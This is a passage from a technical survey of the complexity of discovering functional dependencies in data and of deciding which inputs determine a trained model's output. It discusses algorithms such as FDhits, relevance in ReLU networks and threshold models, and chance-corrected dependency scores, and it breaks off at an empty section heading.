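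If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the table has a dependency that does not follow from the rules. Babin proves that the rules imply every dependency in the table if the formula has no satisfying assignment. For the formula in the first section, the construction gives a table with 82 rows and 23 columns. One dependency that does not follow from the rules is that "A false", "B false" and "C true" determine x, since this assignment satisfies all four brackets.

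This also means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can generate the determining sets in a minimum cover of a table's dependencies in output-polynomial time, because such an algorithm would let us check in polynomial time whether a given list of dependencies is complete. If the list is complete, a minimum cover has no more dependencies than the list, so we can calculate in advance how long the algorithm could take. We run it for that long and answer "no" if it has not finished or if its output is not equivalent to the list.

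The hard part is finding the dependencies in the table. Given a list of dependencies that implies all the others, David Maier's 1979 algorithm reduces it to a minimum cover in polynomial time.

Babin points out that the result does not settle the transversal hypergraph problem, and so does not settle the problem of listing all minimal determining sets for one target. The proof depends on chains of dependencies that run through helper columns, and these chains do not exist when only one column is a target.

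The two tasks also allow different amounts of time. In the example with 41 dependencies, an output-polynomial algorithm that lists the determining sets of y can take time polynomial in the list's length, 3.5 billion. An algorithm that finds a minimum cover must finish in time polynomial in the size of the table and the 41 dependencies. Babin's theorem is therefore compatible with an earlier result, which Bläsius and colleagues recount, that listing every minimal dependency for every target has an output-polynomial algorithm if and only if the transversal hypergraph problem has one.

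Babin's theorem does not apply to finding which inputs determine a model's output in a table, because the output is the only target. It does apply if the explanation must also describe how the inputs depend on each other, for instance to show which combinations of inputs are realistic.

### Why programs often succeed anyway

*Discovering Functional Dependencies through Hitting Set Enumeration* (Bleifuß, Papenbrock and colleagues, 2024) introduced FDhits, which lists all minimal dependencies in a table. FDhits samples some pairs of rows instead of comparing them all, notes their difference sets and looks for minimal hitting sets of this partial collection. It then checks each candidate against the whole table. If two rows agree on the candidate set but have different targets, it adds their difference set to the collection and continues from where it was.

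FDhits finds the hitting sets with a search method called MMCS. The search picks a difference set that its current selection does not hit and tries each of that set's columns in turn. In the A, B, C table, it might start with {B, C}. Selecting C also hits {A, C}, so {C} is a solution. If it selects B instead, it still has to hit {A, C}. It has already dealt with the hitting sets that contain C, so it adds A and gets {A, B}. The search abandons a branch once a selected column becomes unnecessary because the other selected columns already hit every difference set that contains it.

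In tests on more than 40 tables, FDhits had a median speedup of 8.1 over HyFD, the best earlier algorithm. On a census table with 42 columns and about 196,000 rows, FDhits took 4.5 seconds, while HyFD had not finished after an hour. FDhits was written in Rust and HyFD in Java, but Bleifuß and colleagues argue that the choice of language cannot account for such large differences. On a server with 64 cores, FDhits took 200 minutes to find all 1,197,767,282 dependencies in a voter table with 94 columns and 7.5 million rows.

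No known worst-case guarantee explains this performance. *Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search Is Not Output-Polynomial* proves that MMCS takes more than output-polynomial time on some collections of sets. The speed of FDhits must therefore depend at least partly on the tables that people use.

One possible explanation is that most dependencies in real tables involve few columns. In a music database that Bläsius and colleagues examined, for example, an event's name and start year determine its end year. They doubt that small size is the whole explanation, because finding a determining set is W[2]-complete when parameterized by the size of the set.

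*Enumeration Algorithms in Data Profiling* (Schirneck, 2022) studies the closely related task of listing the minimal sets of columns that identify every row. These are the minimal hitting sets of the difference sets for all pairs of rows. If the size of the minimal sets has a fixed limit, Schirneck's algorithm takes polynomial time between consecutive solutions. The exponent depends on the limit, so this does not conflict with the W[2] result.

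Schirneck also found that the difference sets left after discarding unnecessary ones usually take up much less space than the original table. A larger table can even have fewer of these remaining sets, partly because more pairs of rows make a very small difference set more likely, and that set makes all the larger sets containing it unnecessary. Bleifuß and colleagues saw a similar effect for dependencies. For the census table, FDhits worked with about 2,000 difference sets, compared with more than 300,000 when they switched off the step that discards unnecessary ones.

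In Schirneck's experiments, computing the difference sets often took much longer than listing the solutions, even though the first step takes polynomial time and the second can take exponential time. This is why FDhits and its predecessor HPIValid, which finds sets that identify rows, start with only a sample of the difference sets. Schirneck's theoretical results are about sets that identify rows, so they support the same explanation for dependencies with a single target only by analogy.

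FDhits lists only exact dependencies, so a single wrong entry in a table can remove a real dependency from the list. Bleifuß and colleagues leave handling such errors to future work.

The number of rows rarely stops the program. It processed a table with 219 million rows in 37 minutes, but ran out of memory on one with 539,166 rows and 223 columns after finding more than a billion dependencies. It had similar trouble with a 31-megabyte table of only 1,000 rows and 618 columns. Most of that table's columns contain numbers with four decimal places, so a few of them are often enough to tell all the rows apart. For most targets, more than half of all combinations of three other columns are minimal determining sets, or over 19 million sets per target. Bleifuß and colleagues question whether a complete list is useful for tables like these.

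## Deciding which inputs a trained model uses at all

An input is relevant to a model if changing it alone can change the model's output. As the checksum example in the first section showed, a table of outputs may not reveal which inputs are relevant. The results below concern exact relevance in a trained model, with the model's output as the only target. They cover every combination of input values, including combinations that never occur in practice, until the section turns to realistic inputs.

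### Why it is hard to rule an input out

Take any logical formula φ and build a model with one extra input y:

output = φ(x) and y.

If some assignment makes φ true, then changing y from 0 to 1 under that assignment changes the output from 0 to 1, so y is relevant. If no assignment makes φ true, the output is always 0 and y is irrelevant. A fast test for relevance would therefore solve SAT quickly.

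Because a pair of settings is enough to prove that an input is relevant, deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete for models written as formulas, and deciding whether it is irrelevant is coNP-complete. The same holds for ReLU networks, because they can compute any formula. When a and b are 0 or 1, 1 − a computes "not a", and max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b".

An input can appear in a model's description and still be irrelevant. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, give the example

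(x₁ or not x₂ or x₅) and (x₂ or x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₄ or not x₅) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₅).

The first and last brackets are both true exactly when "not x₂ or x₅" is true, whatever the value of x₁. So x₁ is irrelevant, although it occurs twice.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes also show that testing relevance is essentially the same problem as testing whether two models are equivalent. An input is irrelevant exactly when fixing it at 0 and fixing it at 1 give the same function. Conversely, one can combine two models into a single model that takes an extra input s and computes the first model when s is 1 and the second when s is 0. The two models are equivalent exactly when s is irrelevant. Relevance is therefore hard to test for an "or of ands" but easy to test for decision trees, because a computer can check whether two trees are equivalent by comparing their leaves.

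### A single weighted threshold can be hard too

A linear threshold model adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose such a model has inputs a, b, c and d with weights 4, 6, 9 and 13, and an extra input e with weight 1. For some whole number T, it outputs 1 when

4a + 6b + 9c + 13d + e ≥ T + 1.

The input e can change the output only if the other four inputs contribute exactly T. If they contribute less, adding 1 is not enough to reach the threshold, and if they contribute more, they reach it without e. For T = 19, e is relevant, because 6 + 13 = 19. For T = 20, e is irrelevant, because no selection of the four weights adds up to 20, the nearest totals being 19 and 22.

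The subset sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a given total, and it is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that deciding whether an input to a linear threshold model is irrelevant is coNP-complete. An input can therefore have a nonzero weight and still never affect the model's output.

This hardness depends on three details of the set-up. First, the weights must have many digits, as in the subset-sum proof for symbolic regression. If they have only four decimal places and their absolute values add up to 100, there are at most about a million possible totals, which is few enough to tabulate.

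Second, the inputs must be discrete. The hardness proofs for linear models by Bassan and colleagues fail if each input can take any value from 0 to 1, although they write that the proofs also work for continuous inputs. In the example with T = 20, setting a to 0.4 and b and d to 1 gives a total of 20.6, and whether the total reaches 21 then depends on e. With such inputs, every input with a nonzero weight is relevant unless the model's output is constant, and checking for a constant output requires only the smallest and largest possible totals.

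Third, the output must be the yes-or-no decision. If the output is the weighted sum itself, an input is relevant exactly when its weight is not zero.

### One minimal set for the whole model

A model has only one minimal set of inputs that determines its output across all possible input values. The central step in Bassan and colleagues' proof is that if two sets of inputs both determine the output, so do the inputs they share.

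Let x and z be two settings that agree on all the shared inputs, and let w take its values from x on S₁ and from z everywhere else. Since w agrees with x on S₁, it has the same output as x. It also agrees with z on all of S₂, because x and z agree on the shared inputs and the rest of S₂ comes from z. So w has the same output as z, and therefore x and z have the same output.

There is only one minimal determining set, because the inputs shared by two different ones would form a smaller determining set. It consists of the relevant inputs. Every determining set must contain all of them, and it can leave out the others because changing irrelevant inputs one at a time never changes the output.

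Tables can have many minimal determining sets because they leave out rows. When every combination is present, changing one input at a time can lead from any row to any other. If the two rows have different outputs, the output must change at some step, and every determining set must include the input changed at that step.

The minimal reason for a single prediction need not be unique. Consider a model with 40 inputs that outputs 1 when at least 20 of them are 1, and suppose all 40 are 1. Any 20 inputs are then a minimal reason for the output, because holding them at 1 guarantees it and holding only 19 of them at 1 does not. This prediction therefore has about 138 billion minimal reasons, while the model's only minimal determining set contains all 40 inputs.

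Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that an input is relevant to a model as a whole exactly when it belongs to a minimal reason for at least one prediction. Every input that appears in a correct, minimal local explanation is therefore relevant to the model. An input that appears in none of the explanations collected so far may still matter for a prediction that nobody has explained.

### Dropping inputs one by one

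Bassan and colleagues describe a simple procedure for finding the minimal determining set. It starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time, checking after each removal whether the remaining inputs still determine the output. If they don't, it puts the removed input back. After one check per input, the remaining set is the minimal one. Because that set is unique, the order of removal does not matter.

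For a neural network, a verification tool can do each check. Given a network and a property, it either proves that the property holds for all allowed inputs or returns a counterexample. To test one binary input, we can join two copies of the network, set the input to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and give both the same values for all the other inputs. The tool then checks whether the two outputs are always equal. Testing 40 inputs takes 40 calls, which can run at the same time because whether one input is relevant does not depend on whether the others are.

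The number of calls is small, but each can take exponential time. Random testing can reduce the work. If two random settings that differ in only one input give different outputs, that input is relevant and needs no verification. But testing can miss rare effects. For example, if φ has 40 variables and a single satisfying assignment, a million random tests of the model "φ(x) and y" would have only about a one in a million chance of showing that y matters.

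If the tool runs out of time on some inputs, keeping them still gives a determining set, although it may be larger than necessary. Dropping an input because no test has found an effect may leave a set that is not determining.

### When the global question is easier than the local one

Bassan and colleagues compare how hard it is to explain a single output of a model with how hard it is to explain all of its outputs. Some of the results for single outputs in the table come from earlier work by Barceló and colleagues.

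| Question | Decision tree | Linear threshold model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this input irrelevant? | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does this set fix every output? | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Do some k inputs fix every output? | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does this set fix one given output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
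| Do some k inputs fix one given output? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In networks and trees, the smallest set of inputs that determines the output is easier to find for the whole model than for a single prediction, because the whole model has only one minimal set. To prove that no k inputs determine a network's output, one only needs k + 1 relevant inputs, each with a pair of settings that shows its effect. A single prediction may have billions of minimal sets of different sizes. Finding the smallest means choosing among them, and in a network even checking one candidate is coNP-complete.

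In a decision tree, an input is relevant if two leaves with different outputs have paths that conflict on that input and no other. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 499,500 pairs of leaves, which a computer can check quickly. Explaining a single prediction requires fixing enough inputs to rule out every leaf with the opposite output. Each of those leaves must have at least one fixed input on which its path differs from the given setting. Finding the smallest such set of inputs is a hitting-set problem, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes show how to build a corresponding tree for any collection of sets.

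For linear models, the local question is easy. In the threshold model above, with T = 20 and all five inputs at 1, the fixed inputs must contribute at least 21 on their own to guarantee the output 1. Picking the largest weights first gives 13 + 9 = 22, so c and d form a smallest reason. This works because the values of the fixed inputs are known. The global question requires checking every combination of values the fixed inputs could take, which leads to the subset sum problem.

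Linear models and networks fall in the same complexity class for all three global questions in the table, and Bassan and colleagues conclude that hidden layers make no difference to these questions. Their conclusion holds for the complexity class but is misleading in practice. A linear model whose weights have few digits is easy to analyze by tabulating totals, while a network can encode a hard formula using only small whole numbers as weights.

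Bassan and colleagues state their results for trees in terms of free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge, but their proof covers only trees. Their algorithm compares pairs of leaves as if a single path led to each leaf, while in a diagram exponentially many paths can lead to the same leaf. Capdevielle and Cifuentes list the complexity of testing relevance in these diagrams as unknown. Blum, Chandra and Wegman published a fast randomized test for the equivalence of such diagrams in 1980, so the open question is whether a fast test can do without randomness.

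An input is redundant for one prediction if it belongs to none of the minimal reasons for that prediction. Capdevielle and Cifuentes give a polynomial-time algorithm for checking this in decision trees, where global irrelevance can also be checked in polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues report that the local check is harder than the global one in decision trees, but the local hardness result applies to decision diagrams, not trees.

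### When only realistic inputs count

The uniqueness proof builds a new setting by mixing values from two others. If some combinations of values never occur, the new setting may be one of them, and the proof fails.

Suppose the model is "Y = C" and C always equals A xor B. Only four of the eight settings are possible, and both {C} and {A, B} are minimal determining sets, just as in the original table. The result of dropping inputs one by one now depends on the order. Trying A first drops A, then B, and leaves {C}, while trying C first leaves {A, B}. Checking each input separately would wrongly drop all three, because any one of them can be dropped alone. No two possible settings differ in only one input, so by the usual definition none of the inputs would be relevant.

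The restriction can also make the smallest determining set harder to find. Suppose a network's only realistic settings are x and every setting with a different output. A set of inputs then determines the output on realistic settings exactly when no other realistic setting matches x on that set, which means that the set's values in x guarantee x's output. The global question is then the same as the local question about x, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks and NP-complete for decision trees. The example is artificial, but it shows that the global question can lose its advantage when some combinations are excluded.

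Even a trivial model can be hard to explain if the rule for which inputs are realistic is complicated. Suppose the model copies its input y, and a setting of the inputs x and y is realistic if φ(x) is true or y is 0. The output is then 0 on all realistic settings exactly when φ has no satisfying assignment.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study how constraints change explanations of single predictions. In one of their examples, the model copies its last input, and a constraint makes that input 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are 1. If there are 40 other inputs, the cutoff is 20, and all 41 inputs are 1, then without the constraint the only minimal reason for the prediction is that the last input is 1. With the constraint, any 20 of the other inputs being 1 is also a minimal reason, which adds about 138 billion reasons.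 Explaining the whole model is much simpler here, because there are only two minimal determining sets, the last input alone and the other 40 together.

Cooper and Amgoud propose discarding a reason if another covers all the same realistic settings and more. In the checksum example, "C = 1" covers two of the four possible settings, including the only one that "A = 0 and B = 1" covers, so only "C = 1" remains. This shortens the list but makes it harder to compute. Deciding whether to keep a given reason is Π₂ᵖ-complete, where Π₂ᵖ is the class of Σ₂ᵖ problems with "yes" and "no" swapped.

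The method can also name an input the model never uses. If the model computes A xor B and ignores C, its outputs on the four possible settings are the same as before, and the preferred reason is still "C = 1". That reason holds only while the checksum is correct.

Checking reasons against only a sample of settings takes less computation. With m settings and n inputs, Cooper and Amgoud can find a minimal reason in time proportional to mn², even if the model is a black box. But these reasons can contradict each other. Suppose a sample contains mice and eagles but no platypuses. Then "it feeds its young with milk" may be a reason for classifying a mouse as a mammal, and "it lays eggs" a reason for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal. These reasons contradict each other for a platypus, which does both.

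### Conditions that every accepted input must meet

A list of relevant inputs does not describe how they affect the output. Some recent work instead looks for short conditions linked to a particular output. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) defines a global necessary reason as a condition that every input with a given output meets. For example, if a model approves loans only for men, "the applicant is male" is a global necessary reason for approval.

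Each condition consists of one or more statements, joined by "and", that an input has a certain value or that two inputs are equal or unequal. In the threshold model with T = 20, "d = 1" is necessary for the output 1, because the other weights add up to only 20 and the total has to reach 21. No stronger condition of this kind is necessary for that output.

Checking whether a condition is necessary is easy for linear models, even though deciding relevance is hard for them. A condition joined by "and" is necessary exactly when each of its parts is, and each part involves at most two inputs. To test a part, one can set its inputs to violate it, give all the other inputs the values that raise the total most, and see whether the total still reaches the threshold. Calautti and colleagues show that the check is also easy for decision trees and diagrams but coNP-complete for networks.

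Any two strongest necessary conditions mean the same thing, because joining two necessary conditions with "and" gives another necessary condition. One can find the strongest by testing every possible part and keeping those that pass. For 40 binary inputs there are 1,640 parts to test, which for a network means up to 1,640 calls to a verification tool. Checking that a proposed condition is the strongest for a network requires showing that it is necessary and that no stronger condition is. Calautti and colleagues prove that this check is complete for DP, a class of problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question.

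The strongest necessary condition may still contain very little information. For the parity of three or more inputs it is empty, because the combinations of input values with an odd number of ones have no value, equality or inequality in common. A combination that meets a necessary condition can also get the other output, as when d is 1 and everything else is 0. The word "necessary" can be confusing, because Bassan and colleagues call an input globally necessary if changing it always changes the output, which is true of every input to parity.

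The counterpart is a condition that guarantees a given output. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (2026), call such a condition a global sufficient reason, although Bassan and colleagues use that name for a determining set. In the paper's loan example, a bank's model approves anyone who has stable employment and either both existing debt and a good credit history or neither.

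Guarantees do not combine as neatly as necessary conditions. In the threshold model with T = 20, "c = 1 and d = 1" guarantees the output 1, and so does "a = 1 and b = 1 and d = 1". Neither condition implies the other, and merging them would require an "or", which the language does not have. With an "or", the whole model becomes

d and (c or (a and b)).

This is a complete global explanation, and it leaves out e.

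Checking a guarantee is easy for linear models but coNP-complete for decision diagrams and networks, even though necessary conditions are easy to check for diagrams. The difference comes from equalities between inputs. If every occurrence of a variable in a 3-SAT formula becomes a separate input, a small diagram can evaluate the formula one bracket at a time. A condition can then require the copies of each variable to be equal, and it guarantees the output 0 exactly when the original formula has no satisfying assignment. For both diagrams and networks, Calautti and colleagues prove that it is Π₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether a guarantee is as general as possible, meaning that no other guarantee covers all the same settings and more.

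### When nearly every input is relevant

The main practical objection to exact relevance is that almost every input usually counts as relevant. An input is relevant if changing it alone changes the output for even one setting of the other inputs, out of what may be trillions. For a function of ten binary inputs chosen at random, the chance that a given input is irrelevant is 1 in 2⁵¹². Trained models are not random functions, but training rarely sets an input's influence to exactly zero, and even a tiny influence can change the output in a borderline case. For a credit model with 200 inputs, 200 computationally demanding checks may show only that all 200 are relevant. Capdevielle and Cifuentes make a similar point about single predictions, where so many inputs can belong to some minimal reason that membership is a poor basis for ranking them.

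One suggestion is to count the input settings at which changing a given input changes the output. In the model "Y = C and (A or B)", C matters at six of the eight settings, while A and B each matter at only two. For a decision tree, computing this count takes time proportional to the square of the tree's size.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes tested this score on decision trees trained on data about California house prices, bicycle rentals and incomes. They compared its rankings with those of SHAP, a common method that divides each prediction among the inputs. The two methods always agreed on the most important input for the housing and bicycle data, but never for the income data, where SHAP ranked family relationship first and the score ranked capital gains first. Capdevielle and Cifuentes favor capital gains based on earlier analyses of the data, many by users of the website Kaggle, but those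 analyses are weak evidence about what these particular trees do.

The count gives every combination of values the same weight, including combinations that never occur. The bicycle data contain both the temperature and the perceived temperature, which usually rise and fall together. The scores of these two inputs varied widely between trees, probably because some trees used one and some used the other. Another way to get a shorter list is to accept a set that determines the output for only most inputs.

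Exact irrelevance is most useful when a model must not use a particular input, such as an applicant's sex. A regulator then needs only one check, and a proof of irrelevance covers every possible applicant. But if an applicant's first name and job history nearly always reveal their sex, a model that uses those inputs can pass the check and still treat men and women differently.

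## Searching data for the best small set of inputs

A nearly correct explanation that uses five inputs can be more useful than an exact one that uses 200. One way to look for such an explanation is to search a data table for a small set of inputs that nearly determines the target. Unless stated otherwise, the results below concern a fixed table with one target. They apply to a trained model only if the table records that model's outputs, and then only with the reservations at the end.

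### Exact dependencies are too fragile in data, and too common

Suppose Y equals C in 999 of a table's 1,000 rows. Because of the one exception, C does not determine Y. *Discovering Reliable Approximate Functional Dependencies* (Mandros, Boley and Vreeken, 2017) points out that measured data normally contains such exceptions, because of noise and small effects that nobody recorded. One remedy is to tolerate a fixed share of exceptions, such as 1%. But the share is hard to choose, and a yes-or-no test does not show how close a rejected set of inputs came to passing.

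Large sets of inputs have the opposite problem, because in a small sample they seem to determine any target. Mandros and colleagues generated 1,000 rows with five random inputs and a random target, each with four possible values. The inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so about 38% of the rows have a combination that occurs nowhere else in the table. There is no other row with the same inputs and a different target, so the inputs seem to fully determine the target in these rows.

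### A graded score, corrected for chance

The fraction of information measures how much of the uncertainty about the target disappears once the inputs are known. It uses Shannon entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of rows in which the target has the value y. The entropy is 0 if the target never varies and 1 bit if it is 0 in half of the rows and 1 in the other half. H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains among rows with the same values of X, averaged over all rows. The fraction of information is

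F = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y).

F is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if the two are independent. In the table with one exception in 1,000 rows, F is about 0.99 for C if zeros and ones are about equally common. F is about 0.7 for the five random inputs, although they contain no information about the target.

To correct for this, Mandros and colleagues take the original F and subtract its average over all possible orders of the target column, since shuffling the column destroys any real connection with the inputs. A program can calculate this average without going through the orders one by one. After shuffling, the number of rows with a given combination of inputs and a given target follows a hypergeometric distribution, so the program can add up the contributions of the possible counts.

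The four-row table from the first section is small enough to do by hand. Y is 0, 1, 1, 0, and so is C.

| Inputs | F | Average F after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are six ways to place two ones in four rows. One matches C and another is its exact opposite, and both give F = 1. The other four give F = 0, so the average is 1/3. A and B together have a different combination in every row, so they would determine the target whatever order its values were in. Their F of 1 is therefore no evidence of a connection, and their corrected score is 0.

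The correction can also hide a real dependency. Mandros and colleagues searched a table of 958 final positions in tic-tac-toe for the cells that best determine whether the first player has won. The best set was the centre and the four corners, with F = 0.61 and a corrected score of 0.45. This is sensible because the centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three and each remaining cell on two. But all nine cells together determine the result exactly, and they score 0 because no two positions in the table are the same, just as A and B score 0 in the small table.

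### Why finding the best set is NP-hard

Without the correction, no search would be needed, because adding an input never lowers F, so the set of all inputs always has the highest score. With the correction, finding the highest-scoring set is NP-hard. Mandros, Boley and Vreeken proved this in *Discovering Reliable Dependencies from Data* (2018), a year after leaving the question open.

The proof starts from set cover, which is the hitting-set problem with the roles of sets and elements exchanged. Given a collection of sets, the task is to choose as few of them as possible so that together they contain every element. Take the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets P = {1, 2}, Q = {3} and R = {2, 3}. No single set contains all three elements, but P and Q together do. The proof turns this problem into a table with one column for each set.

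| Row | P | Q | R | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | a |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | a |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 7 | + | − | − | c |
| 8 | − | + | − | c |
| 9 | − | − | + | c |
| 10 | − | − | − | c |

Rows 1 to 3 each represent an element. In these rows, a column contains the element's number if the column's set includes that element, and 0 if not. With only column P selected, row 3 has a 0, like rows 4 to 6, but a different target. Adding column Q, which has a 3 in row 3, removes the conflict. The selected columns therefore determine the target exactly when their sets cover every element.

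Rows 7 to 10 make small covers score higher than large ones. They all have the target c, so they never create a conflict. But every extra column gives one more of these rows a combination of its own. More distinct combinations raise the average after shuffling, which lowers the corrected score.

In a table this small, though, the correction is so large that Q alone wrongly gets the highest corrected score, even though it covers only one element. Mandros and colleagues solve this by copying all the rows many times. Copying leaves every proportion in the table unchanged, so F stays the same, but the correction shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of copies. For ten rows, their formula gives 30 copies.

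| Columns | Cover? | F | Corrected, 10 rows | Corrected, 300 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | no | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| P | no | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| P and Q | yes | 1 | 0.30 | 0.981 |
| P, Q and R | yes | 1 | 0.20 | 0.978 |

With 300 rows, both covers score well above the other selections, and the correction only determines which of the two scores higher. In general, for a table with l rows, leaving even one element uncovered loses at least 2/l bits of information, and about 3l copies of the table are enough to make the correction for every cover smaller than that loss. The copied table is still polynomial in size, so a fast method for finding the highest corrected score would also solve set cover quickly.

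The table in the proof contains no noise, and the best set of inputs determines the target exactly. So replacing the yes-or-no test with a graded score does not make the worst case easier.

Mandros and colleagues state that an extension of their proof rules out a fully polynomial approximation scheme unless P = NP. Such a scheme is an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the best score, in time polynomial in both the size of the table and the precision demanded. In the 300-row table, any set that reaches 99.9% of the best score must be a smallest cover, so a scheme set to that precision would find one. The result does not rule out weaker guarantees, such as always reaching half of the best score.

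### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is an exact search designed to skip most of the possible sets. It starts with single inputs and adds more inputs to them. Like the top-k search for exact dependencies, it skips a branch (all the extensions of a set) when an upper bound shows that none can score higher than the best set found so far.

The bound from 2017 relies on F never being more than 1 and the correction never decreasing when a set grows. No extension of a set can therefore score more than 1 minus that set's correction. In the four-row table, this limit is 2/3 for extensions of each of A, B and C. Since C already scores 2/3, the search can stop after looking at three sets.

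The 2018 paper improves the bound by adding the target to the set as if it were an input. This raises F to 1 with the smallest possible increase in the correction, so no extension with real inputs can score higher. A and Y together have a different combination of values in each of the four rows, so the correction is 1 and the bound is 0. No set containing A can therefore score above 0, whereas the old bound allowed scores up to 2/3. On a table of hand movements with 90 inputs, the better bound cut the number of sets examined from 163,630 to 213.

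When an exact search would take too long, the user can set a guarantee factor α between 0 and 1. The search then drops a branch if α times its bound is no higher than the best score so far. The resulting set always scores at least α times the true maximum. With α = 1 the result is optimal, and with α = 0.5 it may score only half the maximum.

### Greedy selection

Greedy selection starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the input that gives the highest score when combined with those already chosen. It continues even if the score drops, then returns the best set it found. For 90 inputs, it evaluates at most 4,095 of the roughly 10²⁷ possible sets.

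There is no known guarantee of how close the result comes to the best set. The standard guarantees for greedy methods require that adding an input never lowers the score, and that each input adds less the more inputs are already in the set. The corrected score has neither property. The method can fail when inputs matter only jointly, like A and B in "A xor B".

Mandros and colleagues compared the two methods on 35 public data sets with 10 to 90 inputs and about 52,000 rows on average. They grouped the values of each numerical input into five bins. For each data set, they chose the largest α, in steps of 0.05, at which branch and bound finished within 90 minutes.

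The two methods reached the same score on 21 data sets. Branch and bound scored higher on seven, by 0.03 on average, and greedy selection scored higher on the remaining seven, by 0.1 on average. Greedy selection can only score higher when α is below 1, because branch and bound returns the optimum when α = 1. Greedy selection found an optimal set of inputs on 16 of the 23 data sets with α = 1.

The other 12 data sets show the limits of the exact method. For three of them, α had to be 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. On a table of positions from the game Connect Four, with 42 inputs and α = 0.10, branch and bound returned a set that scored 0.10, while greedy selection found one that scored 0.29. The guarantee is no help here, because with a score of 0.10 at α = 0.10, the best score could still be 1. It is also unknown how far greedy selection was from the optimum on these 12 data sets, which include most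 of those with many inputs.

In 2018, branch and bound took 296 seconds on average and greedy selection took 32, though these times are now mainly of historical interest. The project page for *Discovering Reliable Dependencies from Data* recommends greedy selection when a guarantee of optimality isn't needed.

### Newer scores and searches

Later work has questioned the score more than the search. In *Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (2023), Parciak, Weytjens and colleagues compared 14 ways of scoring a dependency on ten real tables. They checked the candidates by hand and found 17 genuine dependencies that errors in the data had broken. A good score should rank these 17 above the other candidates. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, plain F reached 0.415 and the corrected score only 0.494.

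A small change to the corrected score raised this to 0.971. Subtracting the shuffled average leaves even a perfect dependency with a score below 1, by an amount that varies with the set of inputs. C, for example, scored 2/3. Parciak and colleagues divide the corrected score by the highest value it could have reached, which brings C's score back to 1.

They present this version as new, but Mandros and colleagues had tested and rejected the same formula in 2017. In very small samples it still indicated dependencies that did not exist, and they expected it to favour very large sets. The two findings are compatible, because the 2023 comparison covered only dependencies with a single input, where that problem is much less severe. The ranking of the scores may not hold for sets of several inputs.

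Both shuffled scores are also slow. In 24 hours on one processor core, they got through 250 of 1,634 candidates, while most other scores took about two minutes for all of them. Parciak and colleagues therefore recommend μ⁺, which came close to the shuffled scores with 0.946. It is based on the probability that two rows with the same inputs also have the same target, and a short formula gives its average after shuffling. In the journal version, Parciak, Weytjens and colleagues (2025) limit the recommendation to single inputs, though they call μ⁺ promising for larger sets. *Discovering Approximate Functional Dependencies using Smoothed Mutual Information* (2020) replaces shuffling with smoothing, which adds a small count to every combination of input and target values. The smoothed score reached only 0.320 in the 2023 comparison.

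Wan and Han (2026), in *Top-k Approximate Functional Dependency Discovery*, search for the dependencies with the highest μ⁺, with every column as a possible target. Their program finds the true top 20 among those with at most five inputs, excluding exact dependencies. It finished on all 41 data sets tested, including one with 82 columns that took just under two hours. Its bound let it skip 99.81% of the candidates in that data set, but none in five others.

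One result shows how a high score can mislead. In a well-known table of census data, the column "fnlwgt" is a statistical weight, roughly the number of people that a row represents. It has a μ⁺ of 0.898 for determining a person's sex. Adding age raises the score to 0.986, and adding family relationship raises it to 0.999. The score is probably high because the Census Bureau takes sex into account when it calculates the weights, so the dependency is real but runs in the opposite direction from the one a reader would assume.

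A dependency can also score high when very few rows can be compared. In *Strength Is Not Value*, Wan and Han (2026) inserted errors into three real tables and used approximate dependencies to find them. One dependency with a μ⁺ above 0.98 detected less than 1% of the relevant errors. A wrong value can be detected only if other rows have the same inputs and a different target, so a dependency is nearly impossible to check if its inputs rarely repeat.

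### What the best set says about a model

The search returns one set with the highest score, or a short list of the top few, rather than all the dependencies. In the set-cover table, P and R together get the same score as P and Q, so a program that reports only one pair leaves out an equally good one. The result also does not include the rule that links the inputs to the target.

If a bank searches its records for the inputs that best determine whether customers repaid their loans, it learns about its customers. A model trained on those records may rely on quite different inputs.

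The size of the best set depends on the amount of data as well as on the model. With more rows, the correction shrinks towards 0 and the corrected score approaches the true F, which never falls when an input is added. If the table held a thousand copies of each of the 958 tic-tac-toe positions, all nine cells together would score almost 1, well above the score for the centre and corners. Accidental duplicate rows have the same effect, because the correction counts each one as new evidence. A short list from a small sample may therefore only mean that there was too little data to support a longer one.

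Adding more rows of the same kind cannot tell apart inputs that always vary together. In the checksum example, the search returns C even if the model computes A xor B and never uses C. Checking whether the model uses C requires running it on an input missing from the table, such as A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1.

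## Querying a model for the best small set of inputs

Anyone who can run a model on inputs they choose can answer questions that can't be answered from a table alone, such as whether the model in the checksum example uses C. Learning theorists call each run a membership query. The results below are about using these queries to look for a small set of inputs that nearly determines a trained model's output. They concern approximate answers for a single target, and most assume that the inputs are statistically independent.

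### Global relevance

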